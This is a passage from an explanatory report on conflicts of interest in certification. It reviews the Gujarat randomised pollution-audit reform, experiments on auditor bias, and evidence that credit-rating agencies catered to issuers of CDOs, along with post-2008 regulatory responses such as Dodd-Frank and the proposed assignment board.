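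### Which of the changes mattered

The economists introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. So the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, and how much came from the payments, the back-checks or the bonus.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could choose lenient ones. Back-checks would give auditors only a weak reason to be honest if leniency still won them clients. Higher fees without back-checks might not help, since an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

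The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group declined during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while the control group had no such jump. But the economists did not assign the bonus at random, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

The other clue is that auditors who had recently had a back-check at a control plant became more accurate at control plants, apparently because they realised that someone might check their work there too. This evidence is tentative, but it suggests that checking can help even when the plant still picks and pays the auditor.

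Duflo and colleagues cite evidence from a companion study that auditors known for accuracy could charge more in the old market. The premium was evidently too small to keep most reports honest.

### Whether Gujarat kept the reform

The pollution board approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, which funds impact evaluations and supported the study. Software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. The new guidelines also require a double-check of the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Random assignment was still in use in 2020, when the board announced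 that it would allot auditors this way for the coming year, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later found serious problems with the scheme. Its *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution, covers 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. Only six calculated the plant's total emissions, and five of those got the figure wrong because the auditors had not converted their units. Some readings did not match the board's own inspections, and the public could not see the audit reports. The state government replied that its limits apply to the concentration of pollution, not the total amount.

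The CAG did not establish whether the mismatched readings favoured the plants, and its sample included power stations and refineries, whereas the experiment covered smaller plants. We therefore can't conclude from its findings that auditors had gone back to shading their reports to please the plants. The findings do show that random assignment cannot make auditors competent or make a regulator follow up on bad reports. The board, for example, had not asked the auditors about the missing figures.

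In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors but leave audit fees to later guidelines. The rules also let auditors take assignments from the company behind a project, which seems to conflict with random assignment. They prohibit other financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they do not address the conflict of interest created by the fee. By June 2026, the government was describing third-party environmental audits as mandatory for industries, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

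### Laboratory tests of who does the hiring

A laboratory experiment can change only the hiring rule, though the payments are usually small and the relationships brief. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, created experimental markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor. Auditors compromised their independence significantly less often when investors had this power. Total gains across the market also appeared to rise.

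Real investors are often too numerous to choose an auditor together. Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, instead had an independent third party hire auditors at random and tell them they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose significantly, even though accurate auditors were no more likely to get work. Quality rose further when the third party considered past accuracy in hiring. The first improvement could have come from removing the manager's power over hiring, the message about investors, or both.

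Practising auditors also seem to respond to who appoints them. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports an experiment with 81 auditors in eastern China, which found that they were more independent when a regulator appointed them. However, formally changing who appoints the auditor may not remove the client's influence. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the choice of a company's auditor to a committee of its board, but *Auditor Hiring Control* presents data suggesting that managers still take part in the choice.

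### Bias that people cannot switch off

An auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading presumably knew it was false. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals often don't realize how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, the threat of punishment may have little effect, because people who think they are being objective see no reason to change.

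Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms judged five cases for which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the rest that they worked for an outside investor. The company group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time, and the investor group 21 per cent. The experiment involved no real client or fee, and the consent form even included the words "Auditor independence and bias".

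In the second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company, or the agents who advised them. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. Moore and colleagues asked them to be impartial and promised an extra $3 for an estimate within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of experts. The experts had valued the company at $14 million, but the sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

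Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the chance of future business from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. But the experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the third experiment, every agent received the same fixed fee, but sellers' agents still gave estimates about $5 million higher than buyers' agents did. The bias remained when agents never met their clients, although it may have been somewhat smaller. Agents could also bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. More than half took the bet, but only a quarter of all agents were that close.

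These results suggest that a fixed fee is not enough if the certifier still sees itself as working for the client. They do not show that paying for accuracy is useless, because the bonus was only $3 and agents had no chance to learn from earlier mistakes. In Gujarat, by contrast, the most accurate auditors earned 50 per cent more than the least accurate, and the research team first showed them how their readings from the previous year had scored.

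### Where the truth is harder to measure

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same spots within days. Many certifiers make judgements that are harder to check, such as whether a company will survive or whether a complicated product is safe. Random assignment and central payment are possible in these fields, but back-checks and accuracy bonuses are much harder to arrange. The Gujarat experiment did not test random assignment and central payment without the other two changes.

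Without back-checks, a certifier on a flat fee could save money by doing careless work, the same problem Bolton and colleagues foresaw for rating agencies paid in advance. A second expert could repeat the assessment, but might have the same blind spots as the first. If the bonus depended on the two agreeing, each would also have a reason to guess the other's answer.

Unclear standards also leave more room for unconscious bias, as in the ambiguous cases that Moore and colleagues gave auditors. Taking the choice of certifier away from the client may therefore matter most in fields where its benefits are hardest to confirm.

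The number of clients also affects how likely an audit team is to be checked. If each client has a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, a team with 15 clients has only about a 4 per cent chance of going a year without one. A team with two clients, as an auditor of frontier AI developers might have, has a 64 per cent chance. Almost every one of its jobs would need a back-check to make it as likely to be checked as the larger team.

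Random assignment can also be inefficient when an auditor needs a long time to understand a client. For financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time. They add that certifiers in concentrated markets have more reputation to protect and may report more honestly even when clients hire them, but the researchers doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator.

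## Statistical studies of credit ratings

Economists cannot directly measure a bond's safety soon after an agency rates it, so they rely on slower or cruder checks. They compare the rating with the output of the agency's own computer model, another agency's rating of the same bond, the price investors paid, or the record of defaults and downgrades years later. Much of their work covers the years before the 2008 crisis, when Moody's, S&P and Fitch all charged issuers and gave top grades to securities built from risky mortgages.

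### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

A bank can put many mortgages into a pool and sell investors claims on the repayments. It divides the claims into slices, called tranches, and losses reach the senior slice only after wiping out those below it. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, and a loan that defaults repays nothing:

| Slice | Share of the pool | Losses it absorbs | If 2% of loans default | If 32% of loans default |
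|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 80% | Everything above 20% | Loses nothing | Loses 15% of its value |
| Middle | 10% | From 10% to 20% | Loses nothing | Loses everything |
| Junior | 10% | The first 10% | Loses 20% of its value | Loses everything |

The safety of the senior slice depends on whether loans tend to default together. If each loan has a 5 per cent chance of default and the loans are independent, the chance that more than 20 default is below one in ten million. Suppose instead that house prices have a one in ten chance of falling, and that 32 per cent of loans default if prices fall and 2 per cent if they don't. The average default rate is still 5 per cent, but the senior slice has about a one in ten chance of losing money. An analyst who estimates the average correctly but misjudges the correlation can give AAA, the highest grade, to a slice that is far too risky for it.

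A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process. An investment bank buys the middle slices of many mortgage pools, or other debts, and slices the new pool. In the example, the middle slices all fail in the same housing slump, so the 30 per cent cushion beneath the new senior slice disappears at once, and that slice is as risky as the slices it came from. If the middle slices failed independently, the same cushion would make the new senior slice almost perfectly safe.

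Griffin, Nickerson and Tang report in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013) that AAA slices made up 75 to 80 per cent of the money that CDOs raised. Bae and colleagues cite White's count of the CDO slices from 2005 to 2007 that S&P originally rated AAA. By the end of June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90 per cent of them, and 80 per cent were below investment grade.

The downgrades alone do not show that S&P favoured its clients, because an honest mistake about house prices would have had the same result.

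### Did ratings exceed the agency's own model?

To rate a CDO, an agency used a computer model to calculate, from data about the underlying assets, how large an AAA slice they could support. Its staff could then depart from the result. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the model's result with the final AAA slice in 916 CDOs that S&P rated between 1997 and 2007.

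In a draft of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2009) reported that 84 per cent of the adjustments made the AAA slice larger. The average adjustment raised the AAA share of the deal by 12.1 percentage points. In the fifth of deals where the model supported the least AAA debt, it allowed 42.6 per cent of the deal to be rated AAA, but 69.4 per cent was. In the fifth where it supported the most, S&P made almost no adjustment. Deals with very different assets therefore ended up with AAA slices of similar size.

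Griffin and Tang examined two good reasons S&P might have had for the adjustments, an experienced manager and insurance against losses, and found that neither explained them. Deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades. If S&P's staff had been using sound information that the model left out, the adjusted deals should have held up at least as well as the others.

The draft also describes a looser default standard. Of the AAA-rated CDOs that closed before April 2007, only 1.4 per cent met the agency's published AAA limit on the chance of default, and most met only the limit for AA, the next grade down. The looser standard added just 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA slice. Griffin and Tang estimate that under S&P's model and standards, the AAA slices would have earned an average grade of BBB, eight steps below AAA.

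The study's main weakness is that its data cannot distinguish analysts who were sincerely too optimistic from analysts who wanted to please a bank. The adjustments help explain why some CDOs did worse than others, but not why nearly all of them did badly.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) gives more direct evidence about motives by comparing two departments of one agency. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored deals after their sale and had different financial incentives. Changes in the underlying assets, delays between the two reports and the market collapse of 2007 did not explain the gap. CDOs rated on the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded. A general lack of skill at the agency cannot easily explain this pattern, though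 staff in the two departments may have differed in ability.

### Shopping or catering?

If issuers shop among honest agencies, a security with two AAA ratings should be safer than a security with one, because the issuer of the second may have tried and failed to get another AAA. If agencies cater to issuers, investors learn little from the extra rating. Griffin and colleagues tested this on 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA debt.

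Investors behaved as though ratings shopping were the danger, demanding a yield about 0.05 percentage points higher on AAA debt that only one of Moody's and S&P had rated. In the smaller sample with full price data, the gap was 0.04 points, which would be worth about $1.5 million to the issuer of a typical deal. A typical rating fee was $500,000, so a second rating paid for itself. Yet single-rated deals performed better. After adjusting for initial yields, asset type and year of issue, their odds of breaching the safety conditions in their contracts were 0.37 times those of deals on which both agencies agreed.

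To find out why, Griffin and colleagues collected both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. For the same assets, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30 per cent on average and their default correlations by 57 per cent. In a common model, these differences were enough to change the size of the AAA slice by about 10 per cent. But in the larger sample, among slices that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96 per cent by value.

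The agencies' adjustments to their model results closed much of the gap between them. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10 per cent larger than S&P's model did, S&P approved a slice about 7 per cent larger than its own model allowed. When S&P's assumptions were more generous by the same margin, Moody's approved a slice 3.5 per cent larger than its own model allowed. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but the investment bank could tell either one what the other was likely to offer. After the crisis began, the agency that had originally judged a deal's assets to be riskier downgraded the deal further than the other did, as one would expect if that agency had set aside a genuine doubt to win the business.

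The comparison of single and double ratings is the weaker evidence, since only 11 per cent of the deals had a single rating. Banks may also have sought two ratings for their worst deals or sold those deals to less careful investors. The sample of 716 CDOs gives stronger support for catering, but it leaves out every deal that one agency refused to rate. Catering also depends on the threat of shopping, because an agency has little reason to match a rival's leniency if the client can't leave.

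Other complex securities also show signs of ordinary ratings shopping. Mandel's *Credit Rating Agencies* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2020) quotes a study of mortgage securities that found much higher losses on single-rated slices below AAA than on slices with several ratings. Griffin and colleagues cite similar results from Benmelech and Dlugosz for the assets inside CDOs, although those data stop in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

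Companies that issue ordinary bonds are less able to shop for ratings. Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company cannot hide a poor rating by either agency, though it can still seek a third. Bae and colleagues describe work by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann in which a Fitch rating acted as a tiebreaker when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade. Mandel quotes a 2019 study in which bonds with upwardly biased ratings were more likely to default. Researchers still cannot determine how common ratings shopping is, because they never see the ratings that issuers requested and then dropped.

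### Did better clients get better ratings?

He, Qian and Strahan (2012) compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary, large issuers received more favourable ratings, but their securities later performed worse. Investors also demanded higher yields on these securities, which suggests that some buyers noticed the favourable treatment. But an issuer's size is only a rough measure of its influence over a particular agency, and large issuers may differ from small ones in many other ways.

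*Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) used a more precise measure, the amount of securitisation business each issuer gave each agency. Between 1999 and 2011, for example, Bank of America gave S&P 76 per cent more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same. If S&P rated Bank of America's securities more favourably than Fitch did, but not Royal Bank of Scotland's, neither bank's general quality could explain the difference.

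Their sample contained 672 deals from 157 issuers. To score a deal, they replaced each slice's rating with the average yield premium that investors demanded for that rating, then averaged these premiums, weighted by slice size. A lower score meant better ratings. An issuer whose business with an agency was one standard deviation larger received a score lower by 41 per cent of the sample average. If the average were 1 percentage point, that issuer's score would be 0.59. The advantage appeared at all three agencies and was greater for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

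Efing and Hau controlled for cash reserves, insurance and late payments on the underlying loans. Because they needed such detailed data, their sample had 620 European deals but only 52 North American ones, so it provides little evidence about the American subprime market. The direction of cause is also uncertain. An agency may favour its best clients, or clients may give more business to an agency that already has a good opinion of their deals.

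Payments for other services raise the same concern. Since 2010, agencies in India have had to disclose what issuers pay them for ratings and for consulting. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (2018), Baghai and Becker compared ratings of the same company in the same year by agencies that did and did not sell it consulting. Agencies that sold consulting gave ratings 0.3 notches higher on average (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A− to A). Ratings also tended to be higher when companies paid more for consulting.

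Among companies with the same rating, those that paid for consulting were more likely to default within a year, and the difference grew with the payment. This counts against the idea that their ratings were higher because the advice made them safer or because the agency learned reassuring facts while advising them. Companies could still have bought consulting from an agency that was already too optimistic about them, and the Indian market may not be typical. Baghai and Becker cite a US sample in which rating fees had no significant link to ratings, but it was too small to rule one out.

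An earlier American study found evidence against favouritism toward large clients. Covitz and Harrison (2003), whose work Bae and colleagues review, examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002. If an agency delayed a downgrade to protect a client, bond prices would fall well before the downgrade came. The market anticipated downgrades of large issuers less than downgrades of others, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. But the test covers only the timing of rating changes, so it would not detect an agency that gave large clients generous ratings from the start.

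### The dispute over Fitch

Fitch was a small agency until the 1990s, then grew quickly through mergers and new business. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, Fitch's average share of ratings rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water and road transport. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to test whether Moody's and S&P became more lenient where Fitch's share grew most.

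When Fitch's market share was about 14 percentage points higher, company ratings from the two older agencies were slightly higher, by 0.19 notches on average. This is equivalent to one company in five gaining a notch. Comparing each company with itself over time reduced the difference to about one company in nine, and that result was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, the difference was equivalent to one bond in 17 gaining a notch.

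Ratings also became less informative as Fitch's share grew. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Bond yields also followed ratings less closely.

Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew fastest in industries that were doing well or were hard to judge. Its growth was not linked to an industry's profits or borrowing, and company accounts predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong. To exclude the effect of later events, they also predicted Fitch's later share of each industry from its 1995 share alone. Ratings shopping by issuers is an unlikely explanation, since Moody's and S&P rated nearly all the bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition left the older agencies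 with less future profit to protect, as in Lo's model.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already removed permanent differences between industries, but differences that change over time are harder to remove. If an industry became safer for reasons that the accounts did not capture, and Fitch expanded there at the same time, the industry's higher ratings would look like inflation. With only about two dozen industries, a few such cases could produce a small effect.

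Evidence from other countries supports Becker and Milbourn. In research on companies around the world, Mingyi Hung and Shiheng Wang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and their colleagues found that global agencies issued more inflated ratings after losing market power (HKUST 2023).

Competition has had better results elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated. They also cite work showing that competition helps among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from investors. Griffin and colleagues cite a study by Xia in which S&P's corporate ratings improved when the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones began competing with it. Unlike Fitch, which had to win over issuers, Egan-Jones and the stock analysts had to win over the people who would use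 their opinions.

### Does it matter who pays?

S&P's corporate ratings rose after it began charging companies in 1974, which is good evidence that payment affects how generously an agency rates. But Jiang and colleagues studied one change at one agency, and a difference between two agencies' ratings cannot show which agency was right. Mandel points out that a cautious rating benefits bond buyers by lowering the price they pay. S&P's ratings may therefore have been too low when investors paid for them.

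Later defaults can help show which ratings were right. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (2019), Badoer, Demiroglu and James compared S&P's company ratings with Egan-Jones's. Among companies with the same S&P rating, those that Egan-Jones rated lower defaulted more often. Those that Egan-Jones rated higher defaulted no less often than those on which the two agencies agreed. Egan-Jones's ratings therefore added useful information only when S&P was more optimistic, which is hard to explain as a simple difference in method.

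S&P was also more likely to give the higher rating when a company issued bonds often or was close to the investment-grade cutoff. Badoer and colleagues then studied mergers and closures of stockbroking firms, which left some companies with fewer analysts covering them for reasons unrelated to the companies. S&P became more generous to those companies than to similar ones that had kept their analysts. Outside scrutiny therefore seems to restrain an issuer-paid agency.

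Investor-paid agencies have conflicts of their own. Under US insurance rules, an insurer had to hold about $1.30 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated BBB, but $4.60 if the rating was BB, so insurers seeking high yields had reason to want generous ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied corporate bonds from 2013 to 2015 and found that Egan-Jones, unlike Moody's, gave better ratings to higher-yielding bonds than to otherwise similar ones, especially near the investment-grade cutoff. Egan-Jones may sometimes just have been more optimistic than the market, and the study covers just over two years. Still, the finding fits the prediction of Opp and colleagues that rules can create demand for inflated ratings, whoever pays for them.

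Mandel makes the broader case for having issuers pay for ratings. Fund managers need to judge the bonds they buy, and households and regulators need to judge the fund managers. Issuer-paid ratings are public, so they can serve both purposes, and journalists, academics and rival investors can check the agency's record. Mandel expects that if investors paid instead, they would press the agencies not to downgrade bonds the investors already own.

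Mandel shows that mortgage securities and CDOs with higher ratings in 2006 defaulted less often over the next ten years, so the agencies had ranked them in roughly the right order. But an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too high, which matters because bank and insurance rules depended on the grade itself. Mandel also argues that agencies face less pressure to inflate ratings because most buyers want several. Griffin and colleagues, however, found that CDOs with two ratings performed worse than those with one, and that each agency moved towards the other's view when it was more lenient.

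### Honest mistakes and wary investors

Modelling errors explain part of the collapse. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that virtually nobody had foreseen what was happening. CDO ratings were very sensitive to the assumed correlation between defaults, and the large disagreements between Moody's and S&P show how little anyone knew about it. *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012) adds that, under standard models, investors should demand much higher yields on CDO slices than on corporate bonds with similar ratings. Investors therefore could not have valued a slice from its rating alone, even if the rating had been accurate.

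Lucas argues that S&P lacked skill, citing its ratings from after the fees for rating new subprime bonds had almost disappeared. Banks issued $509 billion of these bonds in 2006 but almost none in 2008. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted losses on 292 of the 400 bonds in a widely followed set of indices. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 as investment grade, including 24 as AAA. In July, UBS predicted that 257 bonds would lose everything, and all of them later did. S&P still rated 39 of them as investment grade when UBS made the prediction.

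This is good evidence that removing the incentive for new fees does not by itself produce accurate ratings, but it doesn't rule out earlier catering. S&P may have been slow to downgrade because doing so would have meant admitting that its original ratings were wrong, and it still had other clients to think about. The UBS forecasts Lucas cites are also his own research, chosen from a market in which many other forecasters were wrong. Lucas accepts that poor skill and catering can reinforce each other, because an agency that earns its fees without being accurate has little reason to stay good at analysis.

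Investors partly allowed for inflated ratings. They demanded higher yields where they could see warning signs, as with mortgage securities from large issuers, CDOs with a single rating and corporate bonds that S&P rated higher than Egan-Jones did. S&P's and Moody's departures from their own models were harder to see, and Griffin and colleagues found that CDO yields did not reflect them. Inflated ratings can do harm even when investors allow for them. Badoer and colleagues found that some companies with generous S&P ratings borrowed from banks and other well-informed lenders instead of selling bonds, because bond buyers doubted the ratings and charged for the risk.

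### Complex securities and ordinary bonds

Several kinds of evidence, with different weaknesses, suggest that rating agencies catered to issuers of CDOs and similar securities. S&P gave more generous ratings than its own model supported, each agency moved towards the other when the other was more lenient, and agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The studies do not show how much of the eventual collapse came from catering and how much from bad assumptions about housing.

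For ordinary corporate bonds, the disagreement over Fitch is unresolved, and the estimated effects are far smaller than for CDOs. Becker and Milbourn estimate effects of 0.06 to 0.19 notches and Baghai and Becker estimate 0.3, while Griffin and Tang's estimate for CDOs is eight notches, the distance from AAA to BBB. One likely reason for the difference is that Moody's and S&P can rate a corporate bond from published accounts even if the company refuses to pay, whereas a CDO's issuer could withhold the data that an agency it had not hired would need.

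A small average difference in ratings can still matter to some companies. In India, the link between consulting fees and ratings was strongest near thresholds such as BBB−, where one notch can determine whether a mutual fund may buy the bond.

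## What changed when rating rules changed

Governments tried several remedies after the 2008 crisis, and each rested on a different idea of why agencies had inflated their ratings. If a strict opinion earned them nothing, earlier payment should help. If they had too little to lose, heavier penalties should. Most of the reforms left the issuer, or the bank arranging its deal, free to choose the agency:

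| Reform | What it changed | Who chooses the agency |
|---|---|---|
| New York agreements, 2008 | Agencies charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage deals | Issuer |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Easier lawsuits, stronger penalties, more disclosure | Issuer |
| Legal settlements, 2015 and 2017 | Large payments and promises of better conduct | Issuer |
| EU rotation rule, 2013 | Some issuers must change agency after four years | Issuer, among the remaining agencies |
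| Section 939F proposal, 2010 | A public board would assign agencies to complex deals | Board (never adopted) |
| US insurance rules, 2009 and 2010 | Loss estimates replace ratings of mortgage securities | Regulators choose the estimator |

### Charging for the first look

In mid-2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached agreements with S&P, Moody's and Fitch. His office had found that the agencies earned nothing for their initial reviews of mortgage pools, so banks could get free previews from several agencies and hire the one with the best rating, according to the announcement carried by Mondo Visione. The agencies agreed to charge for an initial review whether or not the bank hired them, as *Agencies agree fee reform* reports. They also agreed to disclose information about the deals that banks submitted to them.

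The new fee made an agency's income only partly independent of a favourable opinion. If a bank pays $100,000 for the review and another $400,000 for the final rating, an agency that is too strict for the bank still loses 80 per cent of the possible income. The bank can also still pay for several previews. Disclosure had more potential, because investors can allow for shopping if they know which agencies a bank approached.

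Nobody could measure the effect of Cuomo's agreements with the rating agencies. The market had already collapsed, so the agencies had no new mortgage securities to rate, and the agreements expired in 2012, according to AP's *NY attorney general looks at ratings agencies* (2013). By then, Cuomo's successor was examining whether the agencies had complied.

### Heavier penalties for wrong ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US response to the crisis, became law in July 2010. Until then, agencies usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions and so protected as free speech. An investor had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Under the act, an investor only had to show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to carry out a reasonable investigation. The act also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies, and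 allowed it to withdraw an agency's recognition for a whole class of securities if its ratings proved inaccurate. It required agencies to disclose their methods and the accuracy of their past ratings.

One provision, which made agencies liable as experts for ratings that issuers quoted in their official filings, failed immediately. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those securities.

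In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) studied corporate bonds from 2006 to 2012 to see whether the threat of punishment improved ratings. After the act, the odds that a bond had a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high as before, other things equal. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall after a downgrade shrank from 1.02 to 0.65 per cent for bond prices and from 2.46 to 1.25 per cent for share prices. The reaction of bond prices to upgrades did not change.

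Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. Investors may sue over a high rating if the company defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating if the company survives. An agency can therefore protect itself by lowering ratings whatever its analysts think, and investors then learn less from a downgrade. The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which left Moody's and S&P with more future profit to protect.

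Dimitrov and colleagues also found that the odds of a "false warning" had risen by a factor of 1.84. This is weaker evidence, because they counted as a false warning every bond rated below investment grade that did not default within a year. Most such bonds survive the year, so even a justified move towards stricter ratings raises the count. The muted price reactions are harder to attribute to other causes. The study controlled for the state of the economy, and the industries with the largest changes had shown no similar shift around the 2001 recession.

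The study covers less than two years after the act, before the SEC had finished many of its rules, and it leaves out the complex securities for which agencies had catered to issuers most. Earlier pressure on agencies had better results. Dimitrov and colleagues cite Cheng and Neamtiu, who found that ratings became more accurate and downgrades more timely after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Stricter ratings had drawbacks for some companies. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Dodd-Frank Act than similar companies without ratings.

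Dodd-Frank also directed regulators to remove ratings from their own rules, which addressed the demand for inflated ratings. *The Game Changer* reports that companies near the investment-grade cutoff became less likely to seek a third rating, usually from Fitch. When Moody's and S&P placed a company on opposite sides of the cutoff, the third rating also affected the company's borrowing costs much less than before. Both results are what we would expect if companies had wanted the third rating partly to satisfy rules.

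### Whether the settlements changed behaviour

S&P paid $1.375 billion in February 2015 to settle government claims over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in January 2017. According to the Justice Department, Moody's acknowledged using a more lenient standard than the one it had published. Both agencies promised to improve, and the D.C. Office of the Attorney General says one settlement required the chief executive to certify compliance every year.

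The market for the securities at issue had largely disappeared, so Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, looked for catering in performance-sensitive debt, which are loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's credit rating falls. In 2005, Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have added 0.01 percentage points of interest, or $225,000 a year if it had borrowed the full amount. An agency that ignores its clients' interests should be equally willing to make either downgrade when the company's finances justify it.

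Herpfer and Maturana followed 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. On average, a company had a 2.57 per cent chance of a downgrade in any quarter. Where a downgrade would have cost the borrower about 0.12 percentage points more in interest (one standard deviation), the chance was 0.67 percentage points lower, a drop of about a quarter. When agencies did downgrade these borrowers, they took about five months longer to do so. Agencies were most reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate.

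The same pattern could arise without favouritism if companies that expect to do well accept loans with steep penalties for a downgrade. Herpfer and Maturana still found the effect when they compared different periods of the same loan, and when they excluded each loan's first two years, the period in which managers' private knowledge should matter most. They did not find it in loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings.

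Companies might also hide bad news from the agencies. The collapse of commodity prices in 2014 and 2015 provided a test of this, because everyone could see that oil and mining companies were in trouble. Even then, agencies mostly downgraded the companies that a downgrade would hurt least.

The pattern did not weaken after the 2008 crisis or after S&P settled. However, the data end in December 2016, before the Moody's settlement, and downgrades are rare, so a modest improvement in the seven quarters after S&P's settlement could have gone undetected. The longer record from 2001 to 2016 is stronger evidence. It also fits the lower ratings that Dimitrov and colleagues found, since an agency can become stricter with all its clients and still be more lenient toward those with the most to lose.

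Banks charged more for loans with steeper downgrade penalties, which suggests they knew about the problem. Later buyers of the loans seem to have taken it into account less, but that evidence comes from only 75 loans.

### Forcing issuers to change agency

*Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) addressed the long relationships that can make an agency reluctant to upset a client. It requires rotation only for re-securitisations, which repackage slices of earlier securitisations, as many CDOs did. An agency that has rated re-securitisations of one originator's assets for four years must stop rating new ones backed by that originator's assets. According to the European Parliament's summary, the rule does not apply when at least four agencies each rate more than 10 per cent of the outstanding products in the market.

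Rotation limits the future fees an agency can earn by pleasing one client. But the issuer still chooses the replacement, so agencies waiting for their turn have a reason to look accommodating. EACT, an association of European corporate treasurers, objected that rotation would force issuers to hire agencies without enough expertise or international recognition, and that some issuers might give up ratings altogether. The rule was unlikely to produce much evidence about ratings in general because it was so narrow. In 2015, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, concluded that it was too soon to assess the new measures on competition and conflicts of interest.

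### The board that would have assigned agencies

In May 2010, the US Senate voted for a more direct remedy, Senator Al Franken's proposal for a board that would assign the work of rating structured securities so that banks could no longer pick the agency. *No Franken-scare for Moody’s* (Barr, 2010) reported that investors doubted the plan would hurt the agencies' finances. A month later, negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced the board with a study. *Reg Reform Conferees Favor Credit Rating Agencies By Striking Franken Amendment* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2010) called the change a major victory for the agencies.

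The compromise became section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act. It required the SEC to study ways of assigning rating agencies and, if it judged an assignment system necessary or appropriate, to set one up. The SEC had to use Franken's design unless it found a better one. In January 2012, the US Government Accountability Office (2012) counted seven alternative ways of paying agencies, none in use. Several of their designers saw little point in developing them further because regulators seemed uninterested. Slightly more public comments to the SEC opposed all the alternatives than favoured the board.

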